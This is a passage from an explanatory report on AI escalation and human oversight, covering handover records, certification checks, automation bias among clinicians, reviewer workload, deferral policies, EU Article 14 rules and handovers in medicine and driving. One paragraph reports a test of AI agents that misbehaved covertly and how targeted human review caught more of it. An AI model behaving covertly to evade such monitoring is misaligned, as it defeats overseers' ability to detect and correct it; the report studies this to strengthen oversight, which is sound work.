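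*InfoAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a simpler scale to infographics. It sets conditions for each part of the picture, for example that a percentage must match its source or an arrow must end at the right segment of a chart. It checks each condition and returns "pass", "fail" or "unknown". The system certifies an infographic only if every critical check passes, so an "unknown" on a critical check blocks certification just as a "fail" does.

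Li and colleagues compared the certificates for 200 infographics with an outside evaluation of the critical requirements:

| | Met the critical requirements | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 106 | 9 | 115 |
| Not certified | 17 | 68 | 85 |

About 92% of the certified infographics met the requirements, compared with 61.5% of all 200. The system still certified nine of the 77 that didn't, a false-accept rate of about 12%. The true rate could be higher, because InfoAgent's semantic checker and the main outside evaluator both use Google's Gemini, so errors they share wouldn't show up in these counts. The certificate also covers only critical requirements, and just 28.5% of the infographics passed the full checklist.

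"Unknown" is useful only if the system returns it often enough to avoid bad guesses but not so often that people have to check everything. A more cautious threshold raised the share of critical checks that returned "unknown" from 5.8% to 15.0% and lowered the error rate among checks that gave a definite result from 9.8% to 6.2%.

### Four points where a person decides

Some open questions need a decision that no further check can supply. Eigner and colleagues let their tools run without interruption but give a person four decisions in checking AI-produced research:

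1. Before the run, the person states the claims, what would count as establishing them, and any interpretation that the system must not choose for itself.
2. After the tools have run, the person reviews the interpretations that the system chose, including any claim that it split in two. If none is what the author meant, the person restates the claim and starts a new run.
3. After an audit has compared each check with the original claim, the person decides what to do about every mismatch. The options are to retry, accept the result with a label, approve a new version of the claim, or stop and list what remains unproved.
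4. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and decides what to change in the paper.

The second decision settles the claim about 0.37. If the author meant a rounded value, the claim is proved. Otherwise the paper should print 1/e.

Nobody can read every check when AI systems produce hundreds of papers, so Eigner and colleagues suggest sending people the claims with split interpretations, conflicting tool results, inconclusive or refuted results, or serious mismatches. A claim that every tool misinterpreted in the same way would appear to have none of these problems, so it might never reach a person. The proposal has also had little testing. The published example covers two short claims and stops before the audit.

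### The handover record

A no-selection outcome that needs a person should come with a record that lets the person decide without repeating the search. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a minimum of five parts: the original task word for word, a summary of progress, the reason for escalating, the saved state of the work, and suggested next steps. A fuller record for a search would contain these fields:

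| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task as understood | The original request, followed by the system's interpretation of it |
| Reason for stopping | The reason from the list above, with the check or missing fact responsible |
| What the system tried | Methods, sources and tools, including those that failed |
| Candidates examined | How many it generated, how many it checked and how many passed |
| Checks | Which ran, with their results, and which couldn't run, with the reason |
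| Evidence against the best candidate | The most serious problem found, in a form that the recipient can reproduce |
| Decision needed | A specific question, the possible answers and who can give them |
| Limits on action | What nobody may do until then, and what may continue |
| Deadline | When the answer stops being useful |
| If nobody replies | The exact action that the system will take |

Including the question's original wording lets the recipient notice if the system misread it. If Aletheia had returned its solutions to ambiguous Erdős problems with only its own version of each question, a reader could have checked the algebra without noticing that the question had changed.

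The recipient needs to know how many candidates were tested, because a pass after many failures is weaker evidence than a pass on the first try. The recipient can't tell these cases apart if the record shows only the candidate that passed.

Evidence against the candidate is most useful when the recipient can rerun it. Sun and colleagues examined a program that had received full marks on a benchmark. It computes the dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector of a small matrix, which must satisfy a simple equation. After 4,083 trials, Agent-as-a-Verifier found a matrix for which the program's result fails the equation, and stored the matrix with both sides of the failed comparison. A programmer can reproduce that failure in seconds, but would have to investigate afresh if the report said only "possible numerical instability". Failed checks and counterexamples can also help an AI agent. When a coding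 agent received them as it worked, it solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, although its runs took about ten times as long.

The record should also separate what software has logged from the model's own assessment. *Handoff Debt* (2026), which concerns coding agents that take over unfinished work, gives an example with one part for the changed files and the latest test result and another for the previous agent's interpretation, uncertainties and recommendation. If the model writes "the main problem is fixed" but the log shows a failed test, the recipient can see the conflict.

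Limits on action need exact wording because the next person or agent may not have the original policy. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests agents that act on a summary without seeing the full policy. Its records specify who can resolve the problem, which actions remain forbidden and which fallback is allowed. If "do not share the file before the owner approves" becomes "approval may be needed" in the summary, the agent reading it may treat the rule as a caveat and share the file.

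Passing on the whole history doesn't guarantee that the recipient understands it. Microsoft Copilot Studio, Intercom Fin and Salesforce Agentforce can give a human representative the conversation or a summary of it, but *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) finds no evidence that any of them tests whether the representative has understood the case. Before a consequential decision, the system could require the recipient to enter which action is on hold and what would release it.

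### Should the record show the best unverified candidate?

The best unverified candidate can save the recipient work. In the InfoAgent results, 17 of the 85 uncertified infographics (20%) met the critical requirements. Many of the others may have needed only a small correction. Repairing a patch that fails one test is often faster than writing a new one, and the failed patch shows the programmer which approach the system took.

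The argument against showing it is that people tend to anchor on the first answer they see. A doctor who reads a proposed diagnosis before examining the patient may look for symptoms that fit it and stop considering alternatives. Reviewers may also trust automated suggestions too much, especially when many cases are waiting. Agent-as-a-Verifier avoids a similar problem by writing the conditions for a correct result before any model checks the candidate against them. A human reviewer could work in the same order.

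A rough calculation can help to decide. Suppose, as with InfoAgent, that an unverified candidate is correct one time in five, and that seeing a correct one saves 30 minutes. The average saving is 6 minutes per case. If a wrong candidate that slips through costs ten hours, showing candidates is worthwhile only if it leads the reviewer to accept fewer than about 1.25% of the wrong ones. If the error costs just 30 minutes, the reviewer could accept up to 25% and showing them would still break even. (The times are invented.)

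For low-stakes work, the record can show the candidate with a clear label. For high-stakes work, it should first show the task, the evidence and the failed checks, and reveal the candidate only after the reviewer has written down an independent answer or the conditions a correct answer must meet. Reviewers should not be able to approve an unverified candidate with one click. If the reviewer cannot check the candidate, showing it adds little and risks anchoring their judgment.

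### Who receives the case, and what happens if nobody replies

Every case needs a named owner. For customer-service agents, *SCOPE* (2026) counts a transfer to a live person as escalation, or a support ticket that a human specialist will handle. It doesn't count a phone number, an e-mail address or a link to a general support page, because the customer still has to find help. With a shared inbox, everyone may assume that somebody else is dealing with the case. In CHAP's end-of-shift handover procedure, responsibility moves only when the recipient accepts it.

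The owner also needs the authority to stop the action. For example, an analyst who can comment on a trade but can't block it shouldn't be the owner. If the recipient lacks that authority, the system should hold the action until the case reaches someone who has it.

The time limit must allow for the person's work as well as the search. If an answer is due in 24 hours and the owner may need four hours to see the case, three to investigate and one to act, the search must stop within 16 hours, even if it has money left. If the search uses all 24 hours, the owner's only option is the default.

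Which default is safe depends on the task. CHAP describes a customer with two active orders who mentions cancelling one without making clear which. The agent asks a colleague a question with fixed options and a default that applies if nobody answers in time. Leaving both orders active is a sensible default if they ship next week, because the customer can still cancel, but it is less sensible if one ships in ten minutes. For some systems, such as a self-driving car in the middle of a motorway, switching off is itself dangerous.

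The rules should be stricter for actions that nobody could undo. Silence must never count as approval to delete the only copy of a file, send money to an unknown account or give a treatment with permanent effects. The system can still do the reversible parts of the task, such as preparing the payment or copying the file, and ask a second person to approve the final step.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers some of these responsibilities in a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), developers should demonstrate before deployment that a system can "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". Under the framework, organisations should also document those limits and how people will oversee the system's output, and assign responsibility for disengaging a system whose results are inconsistent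 with its intended use.

The framework lets each organisation set its own time limits and defaults, so a team has to test the ones it chooses. It could submit tasks that the system can't solve, disconnect a necessary check, or leave a handover unanswered, then see whether the right person receives the case and the default takes effect. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

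### A payment agent that can't confirm an invoice

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. A pump manufacturer sends an invoice for €48,200 that lists a new bank account. Three purchase orders are open, and the money could go to the old account or the new one, so the agent considers six possible payments. Four fail because the invoice doesn't match the order. The other two are for the right order but go to different accounts.

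The agent sends this record to the accounts department on Wednesday morning (all the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task as understood | "Pay this month's invoices by their due dates." This includes the pump invoice, due on Friday. |
| Reason for stopping | A decisive check couldn't run: the owner of the new account is unconfirmed. |
| What the agent tried | It compared orders and delivery notes, searched past correspondence and queried the bank's account-name service twice. |
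| Candidates examined | Six. Four failed on the amount, and two remain. |
| Checks that passed | Order amount, delivery, no earlier payment of this invoice |
| Check that couldn't run | Account ownership: the bank's service returned no result. |
| Evidence against the new account | The only support for it is an e-mail that arrived two days before the invoice. |
| Decision needed | Does the new account belong to the supplier? Call the number in the signed contract, not the one on the invoice. |
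| Limits on action | No payment to either account. Other invoices may go ahead. |
| Owner | Marta Lind, who can block or release payments. Her deputy takes over at noon on Thursday. |
| Deadline | Friday at 14:00, the last payment run before the invoice is overdue |
| If nobody replies | Hold the payment, keep the case open and warn the supplier, through the contact details in the contract, that it will be late. |

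Agent-as-a-Verifier's rules would rate paying the new account "partial", because every check that ran has passed but a necessary one is missing. InfoAgent's rule would also block certification, because a critical item is "unknown". More search can't help, because the agent has already examined all six payments. Asking five AI judges to read the e-mail wouldn't help much either, because a careful fraudster would write a convincing one.

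Holding the payment is the default because a wrong payment costs far more than a late one. Suppose late payment costs €100, and money sent to a fraudster cannot be recovered. Compared with holding the payment, paying the right account gains €100 and paying the wrong one loses €48,200. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the account is right exceeds 48,200/(48,200 + 100), or about 99.8%. An unconfirmed e-mail provides much less certainty than that.

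Holding might not be safe if the costs were different. If the supplier would stop a delivery and cause a further €60,000 of damage, the bar would fall to about 45%. Either choice could then do serious harm, so the agent should phone a manager at once instead of waiting until Friday for a reply. Bank regulators also supervise such decisions. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) includes payments in its framework for examining banks' use of AI, which has sections on human controls and on classifying systems by risk.

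To limit anchoring, Lind's form doesn't display the new account number. She calls the supplier, asks for the number and types it in, and the software compares it with the invoice. If the two match, the missing check has passed and she can release the payment. If the supplier knows nothing about a new account, that refutes the candidate, and Lind blocks the account and reports the e-mail as attempted fraud. If nobody at the supplier answers by Friday afternoon, the payment stays on hold.

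## Can the human who receives the case do better?

A person who receives an escalated case can do better than the system, but not always by enough to justify the handover. Reviewers accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones, like any other verifier. In several experiments, seeing a wrong answer from an AI made doctors less accurate than they were on their own.

### What a handover is worth

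The system should answer when its chance of being correct reaches a threshold that depends on h, the value of handing the case to a human reviewer. Suppose again that a correct answer is worth b = 1 and a wrong one loses c = 9. Suppose also that the reviewer's final decision is right 80% of the time.

1. Before counting the reviewer's time, handing over is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.
2. The bar for answering is (c + h)/(b + c) = (9 − 1)/10 = 80%.

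With h = 0, the bar was 90%. It now equals the reviewer's accuracy, because when two decision-makers' mistakes carry the same penalty, the better choice is the one who is right more often. If the review itself carries a penalty of 0.5, the bar drops to 75%.

These bars compare answering only with handing over. A third option is to take no action, which is worth 0 if nothing gets worse in the meantime:

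| Chance that the system is correct | Answer | Hand over | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 85% | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 95% | +0.5 | −1 | 0 |

Doing nothing is the best choice whenever both the system and the reviewer are right less than 90% of the time. If doing nothing causes harm, the ranking of the options changes. With a loss of 1.5, the system should hand the case to the reviewer if it is right 70% of the time and answer if it is right 85% of the time.

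Handing over is worth more when the reviewer can also decline to decide. Suppose the reviewer is right on 60% of cases, wrong on 3% and undecided on the other 37%, which then get no action. Handing over is worth 0.6 − 0.27 = +0.33, although the reviewer gets fewer cases right than before. A form that offers only "approve" and "reject" removes this option.

The reviewer's accuracy has to be measured on escalated cases, because someone who is right on 95% of everyday cases may do much worse on cases that a long search failed to solve.

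### Learning to defer

A system that decides when to defer using only its own confidence may hand over cases that the reviewer finds even harder. Learning to defer avoids this by training the system on the joint result of machine and human. Each training case includes the correct answer and a person's decision. Training penalizes the system for its own mistakes on cases it keeps and for the person's mistakes on cases it hands over.

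Suppose a system is right on 70% of both X-rays and blood tests, while the human reviewer is right on 95% of the X-rays and 60% of the blood tests. With equal numbers of each, sending every case to the reviewer gives 77.5% correct decisions, while sending only the X-rays gives 82.5%. The system's confidence alone couldn't show which cases to send, because it was the same for both types.

Researchers usually estimate the joint result by combining the model's answers with decisions that people made without any AI. This assumes that being told the AI has abstained doesn't change how people decide. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states.

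The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They did three cases without AI and six with it. A random half saw all the AI's predictions. For the others, the message "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. On the conditions where the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction, the results were:

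| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 62% |
| The AI's wrong prediction | 50% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% |

Hiding the wrong predictions undid less than half the damage. Clinicians who saw the message also left more conditions untreated than those working without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though each had ticked a box saying that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

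The experiment used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide, so a real system would be less accurate at hiding wrong predictions. Even so, a team that estimated its reviewers' accuracy from decisions made without AI would have expected 62% here but got 55%. Teams should test reviewers with the handover message they will see in use.

### When experts accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest measured effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms after seeing an AI's suggested ratings, 12 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong out of 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right,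 but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

A more recent study shows both the benefit and the harm. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from CORA, an AI assistant, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also allow a breakdown by whether CORA was right:

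| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

CORA alone was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so the physicians would have done better on average by always accepting its answer. But a system escalates a case because its answer may be wrong. When CORA was wrong, the physicians were right about half the time at first and about a third of the time in the end.

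Citations seemed to make the wrong answers more convincing. In 48 decisions, a physician had the right answer before seeing a wrong one from CORA. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so a physician who already believed CORA's answer may have been more inclined to see support for it.

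Other medical trials also show that adding a person doesn't guarantee a better result than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than those without it, but took longer. They did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial had a similar result whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the physician.

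The size of the bias varies a great deal. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found clear automation bias in only about 7% of cases among pathologists, who tended to keep their initial assessments whether or not the AI was right. The bias wasn't more frequent under time pressure, though there were too few cases to rule out an effect. Time pressure did seem to make the resulting errors worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion if fixing it took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

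Committing to an answer first, as the pathologists and Chanda's physicians did, is therefore a sensible but incomplete precaution. The physicians still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA contradicted it.

### A confirmation is not a check

Many systems require a person to approve each step, but the person may approve it without checking anything. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSLR, which uses AI agents to help researchers review scientific literature. The user has to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report, but a single confirmation is enough each time.

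In a survey of 63 people who had used CoSLR for about 15 minutes, 35% reported high trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". The survey measured attitudes, and Islam and colleagues did not observe anyone skipping a check. Some participants may also have taken the question to mean checking beyond the three required approvals. Either way, the design has a gap, because the log looks the same whether a user read every source or none.

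Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, attributes careless approval mainly to the effort that checking takes. If checking a change takes an hour and approving it takes a second, even conscientious reviewers will skim. In five supporting experiments that Jarmak cites, people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when checking took less effort or mistakes mattered more to them.

A long explanation from the AI may only give the reviewer more to read. Suppose a coding agent changes how a program retries a failed request. A record of the retry limit, the errors that trigger a retry, and a test that simulates a failure and recovery would be more useful than an assurance that the new version won't overload the server. The reviewer can run the test and see whether the retries stop.

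Making approval slightly harder can also help. Jarmak describes an experiment with 199 participants on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance where explanations had not, but didn't eliminate it, and people liked the most effective versions least. Jarmak therefore suggests using it only for risky approvals, with a question about the change itself. "Which user should still be unable to open this file, and which test shows it?" is harder to answer without looking at the change than "Have you reviewed this?"

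A team can test its reviewers by mixing in answers that it knows are wrong. If they approve 30 out of 100 of these wrong answers, their false-accept rate is about 30%, which the approval log alone cannot show.

### When there are more cases than reviewers can handle

Suppose a system handles 10,000 tasks a day and escalates 5% of them. Reviewing those 500 cases at 15 minutes each takes 125 hours a day, which requires 21 people if each can do six hours of careful work. A team of ten can review only 240 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 260 cases a day unless the reviewers cut the time per case to about seven minutes. If that lowers their accuracy from 80% to 70%, the value of a handover in the earlier example falls from −1 to −2.

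Many of those cases may be false alarms. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 tasks contain a serious mistake, and a monitor flags 90 of them along with 4% of the 9,900 sound ones. That makes 486 flags, of which 396, or more than four in five, are false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave 189 flags, which would take only 47 hours to review. In this example, a better monitor would save more time than the ten reviewers have.

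When there still isn't enough time, the team should review the cases where review adds the most value per minute, which are not always the most uncertain. If a 30-minute review raises the expected value of one case by 2 and a 5-minute review raises another by 0.8, the shorter review adds more than twice as much per minute.

Coding agents make the shortage obvious. Jarmak cites a report that one system at the payments company Stripe produces over 1,300 proposed code changes a week. Jarmak recommends automatic rules for clear violations, such as writing to a forbidden folder, and AI judges for questions that depend on context. People should then decide the flagged cases before the changes go live, while rejecting them can still prevent harm. They should also review a random sample of unflagged changes, because otherwise nobody will know what the checks miss.

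There is some evidence for this kind of targeting. In a test of AI agents that misbehaved covertly, Kale and colleagues found that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, escalating selected cases to people detected about 15% more misbehaviour than spreading human attention over all cases. Jarmak cautions that the test wasn't on production software, and that no independent measurement supports using rules first, then AI judges, then people.

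### Agents competing for one person's attention

A system can also save reviewers' time by looking for missing information itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks one fact, such as the longest delivery time that a purchasing manager will accept. It can search (here, look through old records), ask the manager, or do other parts of its task.

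Every failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact. If there is a 60% chance that they contain it, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 21% chance of success, and after four failures it has a 4% chance.

For a single agent with no other work to do, the best policy has two thresholds on the number of failed searches. One determines when the agent asks the manager. The other determines when it stops searching while it waits for a reply. After the agent has asked, another search is worthwhile if

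chance of success × (cost of the manager's answer + expected cost of waiting) > cost of the search

In Wang and colleagues' example, the manager is available in half of the time periods, so the expected wait is two periods. The manager's answer costs 1 and each period of delay costs 1, which brings the expected cost of asking to 3. A search costs 0.1, so it is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 0.1/3, or about 3.3%. The agent stops searching after five failures.

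The threshold for asking also depends on the penalty for interrupting the manager. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If it is 8, the agent should ask after three failures, and if it is 60, after six. At 60, the agent keeps searching past the point where it would stop if it had already asked, because finding the fact would still avoid the interruption.

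An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask the manager for help sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for a reply, whereas searching would take time away from the work. Judging agents by how rarely they ask for help would therefore penalise some that are using everyone's time well.

With several agents, these thresholds are no longer enough, and no priority score that considers each task separately always gives the best order. Suppose task A is urgent but its missing fact is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its fact probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the manager should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the manager can resolve, the manager should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find the missing fact itself in the meantime, leaving the manager free for C.

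Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much each task in a pair delays the other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18–31% below that of three standard rules. But the model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so it overstates the value of asking a reviewer who is right 80% of the time. It also assumes that the agents know all the probabilities.

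### Making an uncheckable answer checkable

If no reviewer can judge an answer as a whole, the system may be able to break it into parts that people can judge. A recommended treatment might depend on claims about the patient's kidney function, the other drugs in use and a published guideline. A doctor can check each claim against the medical record or the guideline. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing such claims with their evidence, their limits and the names of the people who have checked them, so that the next reviewer doesn't have to start again.

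Splitting an answer into separate claims doesn't show that the conclusion follows from them. It also creates more opportunities for error. A reviewer who judges each of ten claims correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their combined verdicts were unreliable.

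For mathematics and fully specified software, the reviewer can ask for a formal proof instead, and then only has to check that the formal statement matches the question.

Zhang and colleagues study another approach, based on interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited resources tests the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover. Suppose an AI claims that its conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as "Lee's two talks don't overlap". In each round, the organiser picks one at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it only after many checks have passed.

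Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a perfectly done check, and let c now be the lowest probability that the human does the check correctly, whatever the AI says.

1. A correctly executed check exposes a false claim with probability at least 1 − q.
2. The human executes the check correctly with probability at least c, so a round exposes a false claim with probability at least c(1 − q).
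3. The false claim therefore passes the round with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q).

More rounds can't make up for a careless reviewer, because each round is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. With q = 0.5 and c = 0.9, a false claim has at most a 55% chance of passing one round and about a 5% chance of passing five. But a true claim is guaranteed only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing all five, even if the AI answers every question properly. With c = 0.99, a false claim passes five rounds at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 95% of the time.

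Several small checks can still be better than one big one. Zhang and colleagues consider checking the product of two large tables of numbers. The reviewer can redo the whole multiplication or use a quick random test that catches a wrong product at least half the time. With their assumed human error rates, five quick tests limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for redoing the multiplication once with the same total effort. If they assume that the full multiplication is half as demanding, the 6.2% limit falls to 3.4%, and the quick tests have almost no advantage. They haven't measured these error rates in people, and their simulations used a second language model as the checker.

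Random questions also work badly when an error is rare. If a schedule breaks only one of its 100 requirements, checking one at random misses the conflict 99% of the time. Even a perfect organiser would need about 300 random checks to cut the chance of accepting the schedule to 5%, while going through the whole list once would take 100. Questioning helps most when a wrong answer would fail a large share of the possible checks.

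The reviewer, not the AI, must decide which checks count. Follow-up questions can be useful, but the AI's answers may steer the reviewer away from the error, so some checks should remain random. An explanation the reviewer can't test is not evidence that the claim is true.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

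- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

The article does not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone it. Under *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education and biometrics. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

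Article 14 sets no minimum accuracy for reviewers, no time per case and no maximum workload. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since Jabbour's clinicians had confirmed in writing what it meant when the AI gave no output and still left more patients untreated. An organisation could give its overseers every power on the list and still leave a team of ten with 125 hours of review a day.

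The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, although EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work. Separate verification matters because, as with panels of AI judges, a second opinion that simply follows the first catches no extra mistakes.

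## How do medicine, driving and software hand over uncheckable cases?

Medical AI systems can pass an uncertain scan to a clinician, self-driving cars can stop and ask a remote worker, and coding agents can leave a proposed change for a maintainer, who has the authority to add code to the project. Handing over is easiest in software, where nothing happens until somebody accepts the change, and hardest in driving, where a car that stops to wait for an answer may block an ambulance.

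| | Medical imaging | Driving | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Gives each scan one score | Compares possible paths many times a second | May write many patches and choose one |
| Verifier | A clinician's reading, then a biopsy or follow-up | The car's own checks, sometimes a remote worker | Tests, then a maintainer |
| When the truth comes out | After days for a biopsy, years for a missed cancer | Often within seconds | After minutes for a failed test, months for a hidden bug |
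| Safe default | The usual reading by clinicians | Stop somewhere out of traffic | Leave the code as it is |
| Who receives the case | A radiologist | A remote worker, or the police and fire crews if nobody answers | A maintainer |
| Time to act | Hours or days | Seconds | Hours or days |

Of the three fields, only software regularly hands people the result of a long search. An AI that reads a scan makes a single prediction, so it has no rejected candidates and no stopping rule. A car's planner searches over paths, but the questions it sends to people each call for a single judgement, such as whether a traffic light is out. The evidence from medicine and driving therefore covers when to hand over and what happens afterwards, but not how long a search should run.

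### Choosing between an AI reading and a clinician

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe CoDoC, a system that decides for each scan whether to rely on an AI's reading or on clinicians. CoDoC, a form of learning to defer, doesn't need access to the scans or any change to the AI model.

1. For each past scan, the hospital supplies the AI's score from 0 (no disease) to 1 (disease), the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis.
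2. CoDoC compares how accurate the AI and the clinicians were at each level of the score.
3. It marks the range of scores where the clinicians did better.
4. If a new scan's score falls in that range, the scan goes to the clinicians. Otherwise CoDoC uses the AI's reading.

In an invented example, the AI was right on 70% of scans with scores between 0.3 and 0.6, and clinicians were right on 85%. On scans with scores below 0.1, the AI was right on 99.5% and clinicians on 99%. CoDoC would give the first group to clinicians and leave the second to the AI. The score doesn't have to be a true probability, because CoDoC uses how often the AI and clinicians were right on earlier scans with similar scores.

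The main test used mammograms from a UK screening programme, where two readers examine each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than this procedure at the same rate of missed cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

Those results came from past scans, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical. The calculation assumes that clinicians would read a scan passed on by an AI as well as they had read it in the ordinary way. A later experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because clinicians made fewer correct treatment decisions after the message "the model defers to you" than clinicians working without AI. Radiologists who received only the scans in CoDoC's deferral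 range would also see harder scans, on average, than before.

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a more cautious handover on about 106,000 women, with results published in 2025 and 2026. An AI scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read each of the highest-risk scans and one read each of the rest. Compared with standard double reading, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and screening found 6.4 cancers per thousand women instead of 5.0. This saves less work than was predicted for CoDoC, but a radiologist may still notice a cancer that the AI wrongly scores as low risk.

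Any such threshold is hard to maintain because a missed cancer may take years to appear, whereas a biopsy can quickly show that a recalled woman was healthy. MASAI needed two years of follow-up to count the cancers diagnosed between screenings. A hospital that replaces its scanner or updates its AI will therefore have data on the new system's false alarms long before it has comparable data on missed cancers.

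### Why a moving car can't simply abstain

A scan does not change while it waits in a queue, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. A driving system that cannot determine the right action must still brake, steer or carry on.

Engineers call the intended fallback a minimal risk condition. In SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, this is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't continue. A level 3 system may rely on a person in the car to take over, but a level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi, must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

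The definition doesn't specify how good the stopping place has to be. A car can stop on the hard shoulder or in the middle of a junction, but only the shoulder is a reasonable place to wait. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, says he has spent four years pushing for a minimum standard. In his view, a car that waits for help by pausing in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3.

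Remote workers at most self-driving car companies don't drive the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the robotaxi company's staff respond to specific requests from a car, which can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. A signal typically takes 0.15 seconds to travel between a car and a US centre, or 0.25 seconds if the centre is abroad. That is fast enough for most questions if a worker is free to answer.

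For the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Several said that a car that can't reach these staff in time is often designed to enter a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. The report points out that this assumes the car can pull over without help. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so an outsider can't work out whether one worker for 43 cars is more than enough or dangerously few.

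A quick reply can also be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash, but the car had been right to stop, and the handover led it to pass the bus illegally.

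All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This is a weak safeguard for a question like the one in Austin, because a car that needs to be told whether the signals are active has little basis for rejecting the answer. Waiting behind a school bus does little harm, so a safer rule would require two independent answers before the car moves off and keep it stopped if they disagree.

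### When hundreds of cars asked at once

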